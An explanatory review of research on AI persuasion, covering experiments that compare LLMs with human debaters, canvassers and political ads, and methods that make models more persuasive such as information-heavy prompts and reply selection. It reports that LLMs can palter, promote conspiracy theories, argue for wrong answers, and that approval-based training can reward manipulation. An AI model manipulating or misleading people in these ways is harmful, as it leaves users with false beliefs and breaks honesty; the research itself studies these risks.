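# AI Persuasion, Perceived Authority and Trust: Do Generative Models Mislead People?

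## What does it mean for an AI's argument to mislead someone?

Generative artificial intelligence is software that produces new text, images, audio or video in response to a request. The large language model (LLM), which learns from a vast body of text to produce new text, including replies in a conversation, is the kind that matters most for persuasion. OpenAI's ChatGPT, the best-known LLM product, had more than 700 million weekly users by 2025. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) note in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that most of these users' messages asked for information or practical guidance. People often ask these systems questions they cannot answer themselves, and bad answers to such questions are the hardest to spot.

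The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, describes the stages in which developers build an LLM. During pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and the training procedure adjusts its internal connection strengths, or "weights", to reduce its mistakes. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Developers may train it on examples of good answers or reward the replies that human raters prefer. Neither stage guarantees that the model's output is true, and a model that has learned the patterns of expert prose can sound like an expert even when the content is wrong.

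Any LLM can generate an argument on request, but calling one "optimised" for persuasion means that somebody has taken a further step to make its arguments more effective. The easiest step is to write a prompt, an instruction to the model, which anyone with access to a chatbot can do and which leaves the model itself unchanged. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested eight such prompts in experiments with 76,977 British adults. The simplest told the model to be as persuasive as possible, while others told it to use storytelling, appeal to the listener's moral values, or provide facts and evidence.

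Post-training alters a model's weights. Hackenburg and colleagues took about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment and trained models to imitate them. They also trained a separate model on 56,283 further conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model produced at least 12 candidate replies, and the separate model picked the one with the highest predicted effect. The researchers also call this post-training, although the model that writes the replies need not change. A headline about "training AI to persuade" can therefore refer to either procedure. Persuasiveness may also increase unintentionally. Bengio and colleagues warn that training on human approval can reward replies that manipulate the people who give it.

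### Persuading and misleading

Most researchers use "persuasion" for any attempt to change what someone believes or does through communication. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), divides persuasion by method. Rational persuasion openly offers relevant facts and sound reasons and leaves the listener free to weigh them. Manipulation bypasses the listener's reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Deception is the type of manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. Some researchers use "persuasion" only for the rational kind, as *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) points out, and Bengio and colleagues describe the border between manipulation and legitimate influence as contested.

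An argument misleads someone when it leaves them with a less accurate belief than before. An LLM that talks someone out of a false conspiracy theory has persuaded them without misleading them. But a courteous, reasoned argument can badly mislead people who lack some important piece of information, a possibility that *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) raises about rational persuasion in particular. Akbulut and colleagues separate harm in the process of persuasion from harm in its outcome. On their account, manipulation wrongs its target even when it fails, while a harmful outcome requires that the person changes their mind or behavior in a way that harms them.

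The most obvious way to mislead someone is to say something false, but a message can also mislead without containing a false statement. Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, discusses a post that gave accurate figures for changes in American poverty under Presidents Trump and Biden. The post encouraged readers to conclude that Trump's policies had cut poverty and Biden's had raised it, while giving too little attention to the pandemic, the temporary relief programmes and the choice of poverty measure. Yi therefore defines misleadingness as the gap between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence supports. This gap is a property of the message, and a message with a wide gap may still mislead nobody, so counting misleading messages does not show how many people were misled. Deliberately using true statements to mislead is called paltering, and Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026)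 found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that LLMs can produce it too.

An AI's argument can mislead someone without any bad intention behind it. LLMs sometimes state falsehoods fluently when nobody has instructed them to, an error that researchers call hallucination. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* distinguishes these errors from misleading output that responds strategically to rewards or instructions. The distinction matters a great deal for deciding who is at fault and what to fix, but much less to someone who asked about a drug dose and now believes the wrong number.

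### Argument, authority and trust

The "elaboration likelihood model", a long-standing theory in psychology that Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) summarise in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, holds that people sometimes think through a message's arguments and sometimes rely on cues such as the credibility of its source. They are more likely to think through the arguments when they have a stake in the matter and know something about it. A person may therefore accept an LLM's answer because of its argument or because of the LLM's perceived authority, meaning the impression that it knows the answer, whether or not it does.

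Style can create that impression. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) connects the certain tone of LLM prose, even on uncertain matters, with the "confidence heuristic", people's tendency to see confident speakers as more knowledgeable and credible. Ordinary conversation encourages this habit because listeners generally assume that speakers have grounds for what they assert. As *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) observes, an LLM's output has the form of such an assertion but comes from learned patterns of language and from training on which responses count as good. Citations also sometimes raise trust even when the cited material gives weak support, according to research that *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reviews.

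Experimenters can partly separate the effects of argument and authority. In one of their four experiments, Jones and colleagues let some participants discuss a question with an LLM and gave others only a hint, which named the assistant and the answer it recommended but offered no reasons. Anyone who changed their mind after the hint was responding to the source. The conversations were substantially more persuasive, which suggests that reasons, or at least the appearance of reasons, add to the persuasive effect. But the conversations do not cleanly isolate the effect of argument, because a reader who cannot check a dozen statistics may weigh them as evidence or may conclude that anything able to produce so many must know the subject.

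Researchers usually treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, a distinction that *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) takes from the human-factors scholars Lee and See. People rely on an LLM when they adopt its answer or act on it, whether or not they say they trust it. Someone may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of research on decisions made with AI advice. A survey in which the public expresses distrust of AI is therefore poor evidence that people ignore its advice.

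People can trust an AI too much or too little. Raees and Papangelis call it over-reliance when people accept wrong advice and under-reliance when they reject correct advice. If an assistant answers nine questions in ten correctly, a user who accepts all ten answers does well overall but over-relies once, while a user who has read about chatbot errors and dismisses all ten rejects nine correct answers. Calibrated trust avoids both mistakes because it matches the source's accuracy, ideally for each kind of question. It is hard to measure. Raees and Papangelis found 22 peer-reviewed studies with objective measures of whether people rely on AI appropriately, with little agreement on which measure to use.

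### How researchers measure persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard experimental design. People in the UK rated their agreement with a policy stance from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a randomly assigned partner, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated the same stance again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, with no attempt to persuade.

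Suppose people who talk to a persuasive AI move from an average of 50 to 62 on a 0–100 scale, while the control group moves from 50 to 51. The persuasive effect is 12 minus 1, or 11 percentage points (pp). Subtracting the control group's one point removes change that would have happened anyway, such as people reconsidering when they see the question again. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed much to begin with. A percentage point is one point on the scale, which is easily confused with a percentage change. A second chatbot with an effect of 22 pp would be 11 pp more persuasive than this one, or 100% more persuasive. The average doesn't show whether everyone shifted a little or a few people shifted a lot.

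Because studies use different scales, reviewers often convert their results into a standardised effect, *g*, which is the difference between two conditions divided by the standard deviation (the spread of people's scores). A *g* of 0.5 means the conditions differ by half a standard deviation.

Converting a change in points to *g* means dividing it by the standard deviation, so changes of similar size can give very different values of *g*. If ratings in the invented example had a standard deviation of 25, the 11 pp effect would be a *g* of 0.44. Costello and colleagues report a rise of 13.6 points as a *g* of 1.19. Their participants had all chosen a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about, so their starting scores were close together and the divisor was small. The meaning of *g* also depends on which conditions are compared. Hölbling and colleagues compare AI persuaders with human ones,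 so a *g* near zero in their review means that the AI did about as well as people did, and both may have changed people's minds.

The same caution applies to percentage points, since comparison groups differ. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group information cards that favoured one side, so their results show what a chatbot adds to one-sided reading. Costello and colleagues compared participants before and after, without a no-persuasion group, because earlier experiments had found almost no change among people who chatted about something unrelated.

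Whether the state should own the railways has no factually correct answer, so a shift of 11 percentage points on that question is evidence of persuasion but not of any change in accuracy. To study misleading directly, researchers need cases where they know the truth. Jones and colleagues wrote 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with a right answer, and in some conversations prompted the LLM to argue for the wrong one. Costello and colleagues ran an automated fact-check on the conspiracy theories their participants had named and classified 91% of them as false, so a rise in belief was nearly always a loss of accuracy. Experiments on political opinions can study misleading only indirectly, by checking the claims the AI made.

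### From single messages to conversations

Researchers began studying live conversations with AI fairly recently. Most studies from 2023 and 2024 had people read one AI-written message and then report their opinion. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, which Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) submitted in September 2024, is typical of the period. Its 4,955 American participants read short texts about vaccine mandates, rigged elections and deportations, some by GPT-4 and some by political consultants, and had no chance to reply. The twelve comparisons that Hölbling and colleagues gathered up to May 2025 come from partway through this shift. Seven used a single message from GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and five used conversations with GPT-4 or two versions of Anthropic's Claude.

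Since 2025, conversation has been the usual format. The writer of a fixed text has to guess the reader's objections, whereas a chatbot can respond to the one the reader has just typed. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the two formats in their 2025 experiments. A conversation with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, shifted opinions 2.94 percentage points further than a 200-word message from the same model, which made it 41% more persuasive. With the larger GPT-4.5, the gap was 3.60 points, or 52%. The single-message results probably understate how persuasive a current chatbot can be in conversation, because they come from early models used in a weaker format.

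Participants in the newer experiments often use the AI for the first time in the study, while people outside the laboratory use the same assistant repeatedly. Jones and colleagues point out that this difference could bias estimates of the AI's influence in either direction. Studying a single conversation would understate the influence of an assistant that someone uses every day if familiarity increases trust, but overstate it if people gradually learn where the assistant goes wrong.

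## Are AI-written arguments more persuasive than human ones?

AI is now more persuasive than humans in text conversations between strangers, even when the humans are experts. The best evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), whose design the previous section describes. Between October 2025 and May 2026, 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations across four experiments. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI.

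Three of the experiments were about political opinions. The persuaders argued for one of ten UK policies, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age. The AI persuaders were six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, of which GPT-4o was the oldest. The researchers instructed all six to persuade by supplying information, the approach that had worked best in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues.

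### The human opponents

The size of AI's lead means little unless we know who the humans were and how hard they tried. The weakest opponents were 132 ordinary workers from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid online studies. They earned £12 an hour, and the most persuasive tenth received an extra £10.

To find more talented amateurs, Hackenburg and colleagues held a three-week elimination tournament in which 1,154 Prolific workers tried to persuade 2,634 other people. The researchers invited roughly the top tenth to the main experiment, and 87 took part. The next group was 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the ten policies by voting for the ones they expected to argue best, and the researchers paid them to study the issues beforehand. The tournament winners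 and the debaters competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They also earned a bonus for each conversation, which depended on how they did relative to the AI and averaged a little over £8.

Debaters and tournament winners may lack the skills of people who persuade for a living, so the researchers hired 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm at £140 an hour. Half of them had held roughly 10,000 or more persuasive conversations in their careers.

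| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople (132) | None | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Selected laypeople (87) | 4 days' notice, about 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers (19) | 7 days' notice | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Elite debaters (56) | 21 days' notice, about 8 hours of paid research and 5 practice conversations | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
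| Coached elite debaters (43 of the 56) | About 8 further hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |

AI shifted opinions by about 12.9 percentage points on average, nearly three times as much as the random laypeople did but only about one and a half times as much as the debaters. The claim that AI is "more persuasive than humans" could therefore describe a very large advantage or a moderate one, depending on the comparison group.

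Even the most persuasive individual scored below AI's average when Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for every layperson and debater. That person, a coached debater, reached 9.9 points, while AI averaged 13.9 in the same two experiments. The method pulls extreme individual scores towards the group's average, because someone with only a dozen or two conversations may look exceptional through luck. Without this adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly higher than AI's, fewer than the 16 or so that chance alone would produce if humans and AI were equally persuasive.

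AI was more persuasive than humans on all ten policies, by between 3.0 and 9.6 points. Its advantage was larger among people who initially disagreed with the policy and so had more room to move. It was also somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, compared with 5.4 for the better informed). The advantage doesn't seem confined to politics. When Jones and colleagues let people discuss reasoning questions with an adviser, participants followed an LLM's advice 83% of the time and another human's 65%.

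### Why AI came out ahead

Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of the debaters a chance to improve by studying the AI, as board-game players have done with AI that can beat them. Their coaching tool let the debaters talk to the AI and read its instructions. It also showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point. The debaters spent two four-hour sessions with the tool, then tried again to persuade listeners.

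They came back writing messages that were 19% longer and contained more facts, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may have done nothing. AI kept a lead of 4.1 points. In the debaters' first experiment the lead had been 6.0 points. (The 4.6 in the table is lower because it uses AI's average over all three political experiments.)

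The second test limited the speed and length of the AI's replies. They had averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters' replies had averaged 54 words and taken about 95 seconds. The researchers made one version of the AI wait about 92 seconds before each reply and aim for about 51 words.

The delay was easy to impose, but the models followed the word limit only loosely. Each day the researchers adjusted the length they requested so that the final average would match their goal. If *E* is the goal, *M* the model's average so far and *p* the share of the data already collected, the new target is (*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*). For example, if the goal is 54 words and a model has averaged 60 by the halfway point, the target for the second half is (54 − 30) / 0.5, or 48 words.

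With these limits, AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The unrestricted AI was 4.2 points more persuasive than the restricted one. Because participants were randomly assigned to one version or the other, this is strong evidence that speed and length together gave AI its advantage.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the reason is information. They used an automated system to pick out every fact-checkable claim and search the web for evidence about it. The unrestricted AI made about 37 such claims per conversation and the restricted AI about 12. Participants' ratings also fit this explanation. When the AI was restricted, ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much participants had learned each fell by nearly 12 points, while ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood fell by only about half as much.

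Human and AI groups that made more claims also tended to be more persuasive. The average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation between the groups' average effects when measured on a logarithmic scale, where going from 5 claims to 10 counts the same as going from 20 to 40. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

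This correlation doesn't establish the cause, because nobody varied the number of claims by itself. The restrictions cut words, speed and claims together. A longer message also has room for explanations and replies to several objections, and making many claims may add to the writer's perceived authority. The 89% is based on a small number of group averages, which smooth out the differences between individual conversations, so it doesn't mean that claims explain 89% of why one person changes their mind and another doesn't.

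One comparison fits the explanation poorly. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies an increase from roughly three claims to between four and five. The restricted AI made about 12 claims but was no more persuasive than they were. Something besides the number of claims must have helped the debaters, who may have chosen better facts or used the same facts better.

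The rules of the chat may have widened the gap between AI and human persuaders. To keep out AI-written text, Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting, and human persuaders could not start typing until their partner had replied. Both rules slow people down, and the AI's advantage was in speed. A campaign worker with a folder of prepared answers might come closer to matching the AI. The human persuaders were also typing to strangers, so they lacked any influence they would have had in person or over people who already trusted them.

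### Donations, accuracy and lasting change

The fourth experiment involved money, because people can change an answer on a questionnaire without giving anything up. After a conversation of about ten minutes, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain concretely what a donation achieves. Some of the same researchers had earlier found that conversations packed with information were comparatively weak at prompting political action, so it was far from certain that this approach would work.

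The canvassers raised donations by 6.6% of the bonus compared with the control group, and the AI raised them by 21.3%, a difference of 14.7 percentage points. (The first version of the paper, from June 2026, reported a difference of 10.8 points.) The AI increased both the share of people who gave and the average gift. Participants also rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques the researchers asked about, although its instructions covered only one of them.

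The AI's advantage was about 15 pence per person. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an assessment for the research organisation Forethought, argues that the researchers overstate this result, because persuading someone to give away a fraction of a pound may tell us little about ordinary giving. This is a good objection, since the money was a bonus people had just earned from the study, which is probably easier to give away than savings. But the canvassers asked for the same small sums and raised less than the AI.

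The accuracy of the persuaders' claims varied widely, with some AI models more accurate on average than the humans and others far less accurate. Participants could barely tell the accurate persuaders from the inaccurate ones (the correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). They therefore had little ability to discount what an unreliable persuader said, though this result doesn't show whether false arguments persuade as well as true ones.

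In September 2026, the researchers invited everyone back, a median of ten months after the first two experiments and about five months after the experiment with canvassers. AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or about 15% of its original size. The human persuaders' effects had also faded substantially. Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus to divide, and the earlier conversation no longer had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

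The researchers preregistered the main experiments but not this follow-up, and people who return to a survey months later may differ from those who don't. Even so, the drop is large enough that the figures in the table, measured right after one conversation, are a poor guide to what people will believe a year later.

### Chatbots and campaign advertisements

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran two experiments with 19,145 participants to compare chatbots with the advertisements that political campaigns already buy. The first, in August 2025, tested four models on two American policies. The chatbots argued against a $15 federal minimum wage and for allowing illegal immigrants to pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents.

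On immigration, some participants watched a 43-second video advertisement in which a person argued for the policy, and others watched a video unrelated to politics. The advertisement increased the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots increased it by 20.3. These figures are changes in the share of supporters, so they are not directly comparable with the shifts on a 0–100 scale that Hackenburg and colleagues report. Chen and colleagues also report results on a five-point scale of agreement. Converted to a 0–100 scale, the increases were about 14 points for the chatbots and 10 for the advertisement, a narrower gap than the one in the share of supporters.

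The minimum-wage comparison is weaker. A technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page, so Chen and colleagues moved the people who saw the blank page into the control group and used an estimate of 9.7 points from an earlier study. Adjusting for differences between the two studies' participants lowered that estimate to 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. This adjustment can correct only for characteristics that both studies measured.

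The second experiment, in November 2025, used newer models from three of the four companies and had no human comparison. Of the seven models Chen and colleagues tested, only the four older ones were in an experiment that also tested an advertisement.

| Persuader | Immigration, August | Minimum wage, August | Both policies, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5 (Anthropic) | 22.4 pp | 15.9 pp | 18.7 pp |
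| Gemini 2.5 Flash, then 3 (Google) | 20.9 pp | 14.1 pp | 14.7 pp |
| GPT-4.1, then GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 19.0 pp | 11.7 pp | 15.6 pp |
| Grok 4 both times (xAI) | 18.8 pp | 12.7 pp | 11.8 pp |
| Advertisement | 13.5 pp | 5.9 pp (earlier study) | No comparison |

Claude came first in every column and Grok usually came last. On immigration, though, the choice of chatbot mattered less than whether people used a chatbot or watched a video advertisement. The best and worst models were 3.6 points apart, while the worst was 5.3 points ahead of the advertisement.

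In November, each chatbot argued against what the participant believed. Arguments for the two policies persuaded 17% to 26% of opponents, depending on the model, while arguments against them persuaded only 8% to 12% of supporters. Chen and colleagues cannot tell whether the chatbots argue better for left-leaning positions or whether these opponents were easier to persuade, because the arguments for and against the policies were tested on different people.

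These experiments compare a human and an AI on unequal terms. The video lasted less than a minute and could not answer questions, whereas a conversation could run for more than eight minutes and typically contained over 600 words from the chatbot. This is a fair test for a campaign choosing between the two methods, provided it can get voters to sit through the conversation. It is much weaker evidence of whether an AI's argument is better than a person's. Comparisons with the debaters and canvassers are better tests of that.

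Another finding by Chen and colleagues complicates the claim-density explanation. In half of the conversations, they gave the chatbots the information-heavy instructions that had worked best in the 2025 experiments, and in the other half they simply asked them to persuade. The information-heavy instructions made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. The researchers then had another model, GPT-5.2, rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. How prominently a conversation featured named sources and numbers was almost unrelated to how far people moved. Suggesting a concrete action, such as signing a petition, had the strongest positive association with persuasion, while rebutting the participant was associated with less persuasion.

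None of these ratings establishes a cause. A chatbot may suggest a petition because someone is already being persuaded, and a person who keeps disagreeing gives it more to rebut. Rating how prominent evidence is also differs from counting claims. But GPT-5's drop came from a randomised comparison, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that more information makes any AI more persuasive.

### Why earlier research found a tie

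A few years ago, the evidence suggested that AI-written and human-written arguments were about equally persuasive. In late 2023, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues compared GPT-4 with eight American political consultants, who wrote 18 short messages between them. When GPT-4 wasn't asked to play a role, it was more persuasive than the consultants by 3.0 percentage points for messages supporting a position and by 2.4 for messages opposing one. Its lead came almost entirely from right-leaning arguments. For example, GPT-4 beat the consultants by 6.3 points when arguing against vaccine mandates, but there was no clear difference when arguing for them.

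All eight consultants were Democrats, so they may have been worse at arguing for positions they rejected. Their right-leaning messages were about as long as the others, so length does not explain the gap. But there were only three human messages for each position, so one or two weak ones could lower the average considerably. Consultants also normally have weeks to work and colleagues to help them. On the positions the consultants presumably believed, the AI and human messages were about equally persuasive.

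A later contest was just as close. *This House Debates AI* describes 100 formal debates between Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model and 20 experienced human debaters. The AI's win rate, based on the verdicts of five raters per debate, was 51.2%, and its average quality score ranked sixth among the 21 debaters. The raters judged who argued better, so the result doesn't show whether anyone in the audience changed their mind.

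Hölbling and colleagues pooled twelve comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference was a *g* of 0.02 in AI's favour, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09, so there was no sign that either AI or humans were more persuasive overall. But the individual results varied widely, and an estimated 76% of that variation (*I²*) reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance.

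If opinions on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, the top of the interval is a lead of about 2 points. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues found larger leads of 4.6 points over elite debaters and 8.2 over random laypeople. Both results can be right, because the interval describes the average of a mixed set of earlier experiments. Those experiments varied so much that the result of a new study with a different design can easily fall outside the interval.

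The designs certainly differed. The models were all older than those tested against the canvassers, and most comparisons used single messages, so the AI could not add information over several turns. The human persuasion ranged from short policy messages written by crowd workers to campaign videos and live debates. Some studies measured changes of opinion, while others asked people how effective a message seemed, which may overstate how much it would change anyone's opinion.

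Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, attributes most of the disagreement to the model, the format and the topic, and concludes that this is why newer models are now more persuasive than humans in live conversation. That is plausible, but the meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues supports it only weakly. None of the three factors made a significant difference on its own. Together they appeared to explain 82% of the variation, but a calculation with five adjustable effects can fit almost any twelve results. The calculation also implied that the GPT-3 family was more persuasive than the GPT-4 family, which is hard to believe. Hölbling and colleagues warn that the result may reflect overfitting, where a calculation captures chance patterns in a small dataset.

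Comparing Chen and colleagues' experiments with their earlier work gives better evidence that the models themselves have improved. Two of the twelve comparisons in the meta-analysis come from a 2025 study by the same team, which tested an older Claude model against campaign advertisements in a similar survey and found no significant difference. By August 2025, all four chatbots they tested on immigration were more persuasive than the advertisement. The participants were different, so this is not a controlled comparison of old and new models, but the survey format and the human-made advertisements had changed very little.

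## What does optimising an AI for persuasion change?

The most thorough evidence comes from experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025. In three experiments, 19 LLMs tried to persuade 42,357 British adults on 707 political issues. Some people joined more than one experiment, so the total across experiments is 76,977 participants. The researchers randomly varied the model, its prompt, any extra training for persuasion and whether the model received information about the participant, so they could estimate the effect of each separately.

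In the best-known results, post-training made AI up to 51% more persuasive, and prompting made it up to 27% more persuasive. The University of Oxford's press release, *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs*, gives both figures without specifying what they are percentages of. They are relative gains, equal to about 3 and 2 percentage points respectively.

| Change | Effect without it | Gain | Relative gain |
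|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in pre-training (predicted) | 10.6 pp | 1.6 pp | 15% |
| Reply selection, small Llama model | 5.9 pp | 3.0 pp | 51% |
| Reply selection, large Llama model | 7.6 pp | 2.1 pp | 28% |
| Reply selection, commercial models | 9.8 pp | 0.6 pp | 6% |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | 8.3 pp | 2.3 pp | 27% |
| Personalisation | 8.5 pp | 0.4 pp | 5% |

These effects are changes in opinion immediately after a conversation. A month later, the effect of talking to GPT-4o had fallen from 8.8 points to 3.2. The effect of a single 200-word message had fallen from 6.1 points to 3.0, so the advantage of conversation had almost disappeared.

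### Model size

Larger models need more computation to train, and Hackenburg and colleagues used this as their measure of size. They took ten open models, whose weights anyone can download, and gave them all the same general training in conversation. The smallest, with half a billion weights, shifted opinions by 1.2 points, and the largest, with 405 billion, by 8.7. On average, ten times more computation added 1.8 points. (The table gives 1.6 because that estimate includes commercial models.)

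Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, size made no clear difference. Ten times more computation brought an estimated gain of 0.3 points, with a confidence interval from −1.2 to 1.9. An earlier experiment, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, had found that each increase in size helped less than the last, but it used 200-word messages, which may be too short to show what a larger model can do.

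A comparison of two versions of GPT-4o suggests that post-training can matter more than size. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the researchers believe the two are equally large. They would expect a hundred times more computation to add 3.2 points. But without the researchers' own reply selection, the gap between the versions was 3.15 points, slightly below that prediction. The prediction also extends a straight line far beyond any model they tested. Outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed, so the result doesn't show which kind of post-training makes a model more persuasive.

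### Training for persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues tested their two training methods, imitation and reply selection, separately and together on a small and a large Llama model. Imitation added 0.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Its training examples were conversations with people who changed their minds more than expected given their starting opinion and background. But any one person may change their mind for reasons that have little to do with the AI's arguments, so many of these conversations probably succeeded by luck.

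Reply selection added 2.3 points on average. It may have worked better because its predicting model had learned from unsuccessful conversations as well as successful ones. The 51% increase comes from the small Llama model, whose persuasive effect rose from 5.9 points to 9.0. Hackenburg and colleagues note that this made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and warn that people with little computing power could therefore build highly persuasive AI.

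The experiment only partly supports this warning. The small model wrote the candidate replies, but the model that chose between them was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service. They showed that a small model can match a large one when a large model picks its replies. Anyone who wanted to avoid using OpenAI would have to train another model to pick the replies, using tens of thousands of conversations with people's opinions recorded before and after.

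Commercial models gained much less from selection. It had no detectable effect in the second experiment and added 0.8 points in the third, where the predicting model chose from 20 candidates. The researchers suggest that these models give very similar replies to the same message, which leaves less to choose from. They also think selection could do more than their method showed, because all the candidates at each turn followed the same prompt.

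### Prompts

The basic prompt, which was only to be as persuasive as possible, had an effect of 8.3 points, compared with 10.6 for the prompt to use facts and evidence. A prompt that let the model mix all the strategies beat the basic prompt by 1.4 points, and one that imitated parliamentary debate beat it by 1.3. Telling stories and describing what other people believe were no better or worse than the basic prompt on average. Appealing to the listener's moral values was 0.8 points worse, and "deep canvassing", in which the persuader first draws out and listens to the other person's views, was 1.5 points worse.

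Hackenburg and colleagues note that stories and careful listening may persuade less well when an AI uses them, for example if people see it as less capable of empathy. The results therefore don't show that these strategies are poor ways to persuade in general.

The prompts also changed how many fact-checkable claims the AI made. In the third experiment, it made about 22 per conversation when told to use facts and 4 with the basic prompt. Across the prompts, each extra claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. Claim density accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasive effect across all the study's conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues later found a similar pattern in their contest between AI and human experts.

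One of the prompts fits this pattern badly. In the third experiment, when told to describe what other people believe, the AI made about 12 claims per conversation, nearly three times as many as with the basic prompt, but was 0.9 points less persuasive. Claims about an issue may persuade people more than claims about how popular a position is, in which case counting claims would miss an important difference between them.

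Besides raising the number of claims, the prompt to use facts also instructed the model to give information the listener was unlikely to know, address misconceptions, avoid emotional appeals, and present everything "clearly and authoritatively". The gain of 2.3 points is the combined effect of these instructions, and some of it may come from perceived authority. It may not carry over to other models, since Chen and colleagues found that similar instructions nearly halved GPT-5's persuasive effect.

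### Personalisation

Many people worry about microtargeting, in which AI would use personal data to work out which argument will sway each individual. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the AI information about a random half of the participants. In the first experiment, the AI received each person's initial rating and written explanation of it. Later experiments added details such as age, education, party and political knowledge, and also used them to train the models. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no version added as much as 1 point.

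Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) reported an apparently much larger effect in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. Their 900 participants held ten-minute debates with either another person or GPT-4, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Half of the opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that a participant would agree more with their opponent afterwards were 81.2% higher than when the opponent was a person without them. This means that when the two kinds of opponent weren't equally persuasive, GPT-4 with these facts was more persuasive 64.4% of the time (1.812 / 2.812).

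The 81.2% figure compares GPT-4 that had personal information with humans who had none, so it combines the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4 and the effect of the information. GPT-4 without the information had already raised the odds by 21.9%. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives 1.487, so the information itself raised the odds by about 48.7%. Salvi and colleagues originally reported this difference as statistically significant, with a *p*-value of 0.04. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues revised the *p*-value to 0.07 after finding a calculation error (*Author Correction*, 2026). The confidence interval runs from −2.9% to 127.6%, and they now say that this comparison cannot establish a benefit from personalisation. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), published the following month, incorrectly cites the 81.2% as the gain from personalisation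 alone.

The two studies don't really conflict, since an interval that wide includes both a negligible effect and a very large one. The format may also have made personal information more useful in the debates. Salvi and colleagues had GPT-4 write only one or two sentences at each of three stages, so it had little chance to learn about its opponent. In the larger study, even an AI without personal information received up to ten messages from the participant. Knowing someone's age and party probably adds little once they have started explaining what they think.

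A better argument for personalisation is that researchers have been using the wrong information. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes Teeny and Matz's view that tailoring a message to someone's demographics won't help if those traits don't matter to that person, and their recommendation to use personality or moral values instead. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz, Teeny and colleagues found that messages ChatGPT had tailored to people's psychological profiles influenced them more than generic ones did, in seven small studies with 1,788 participants altogether.

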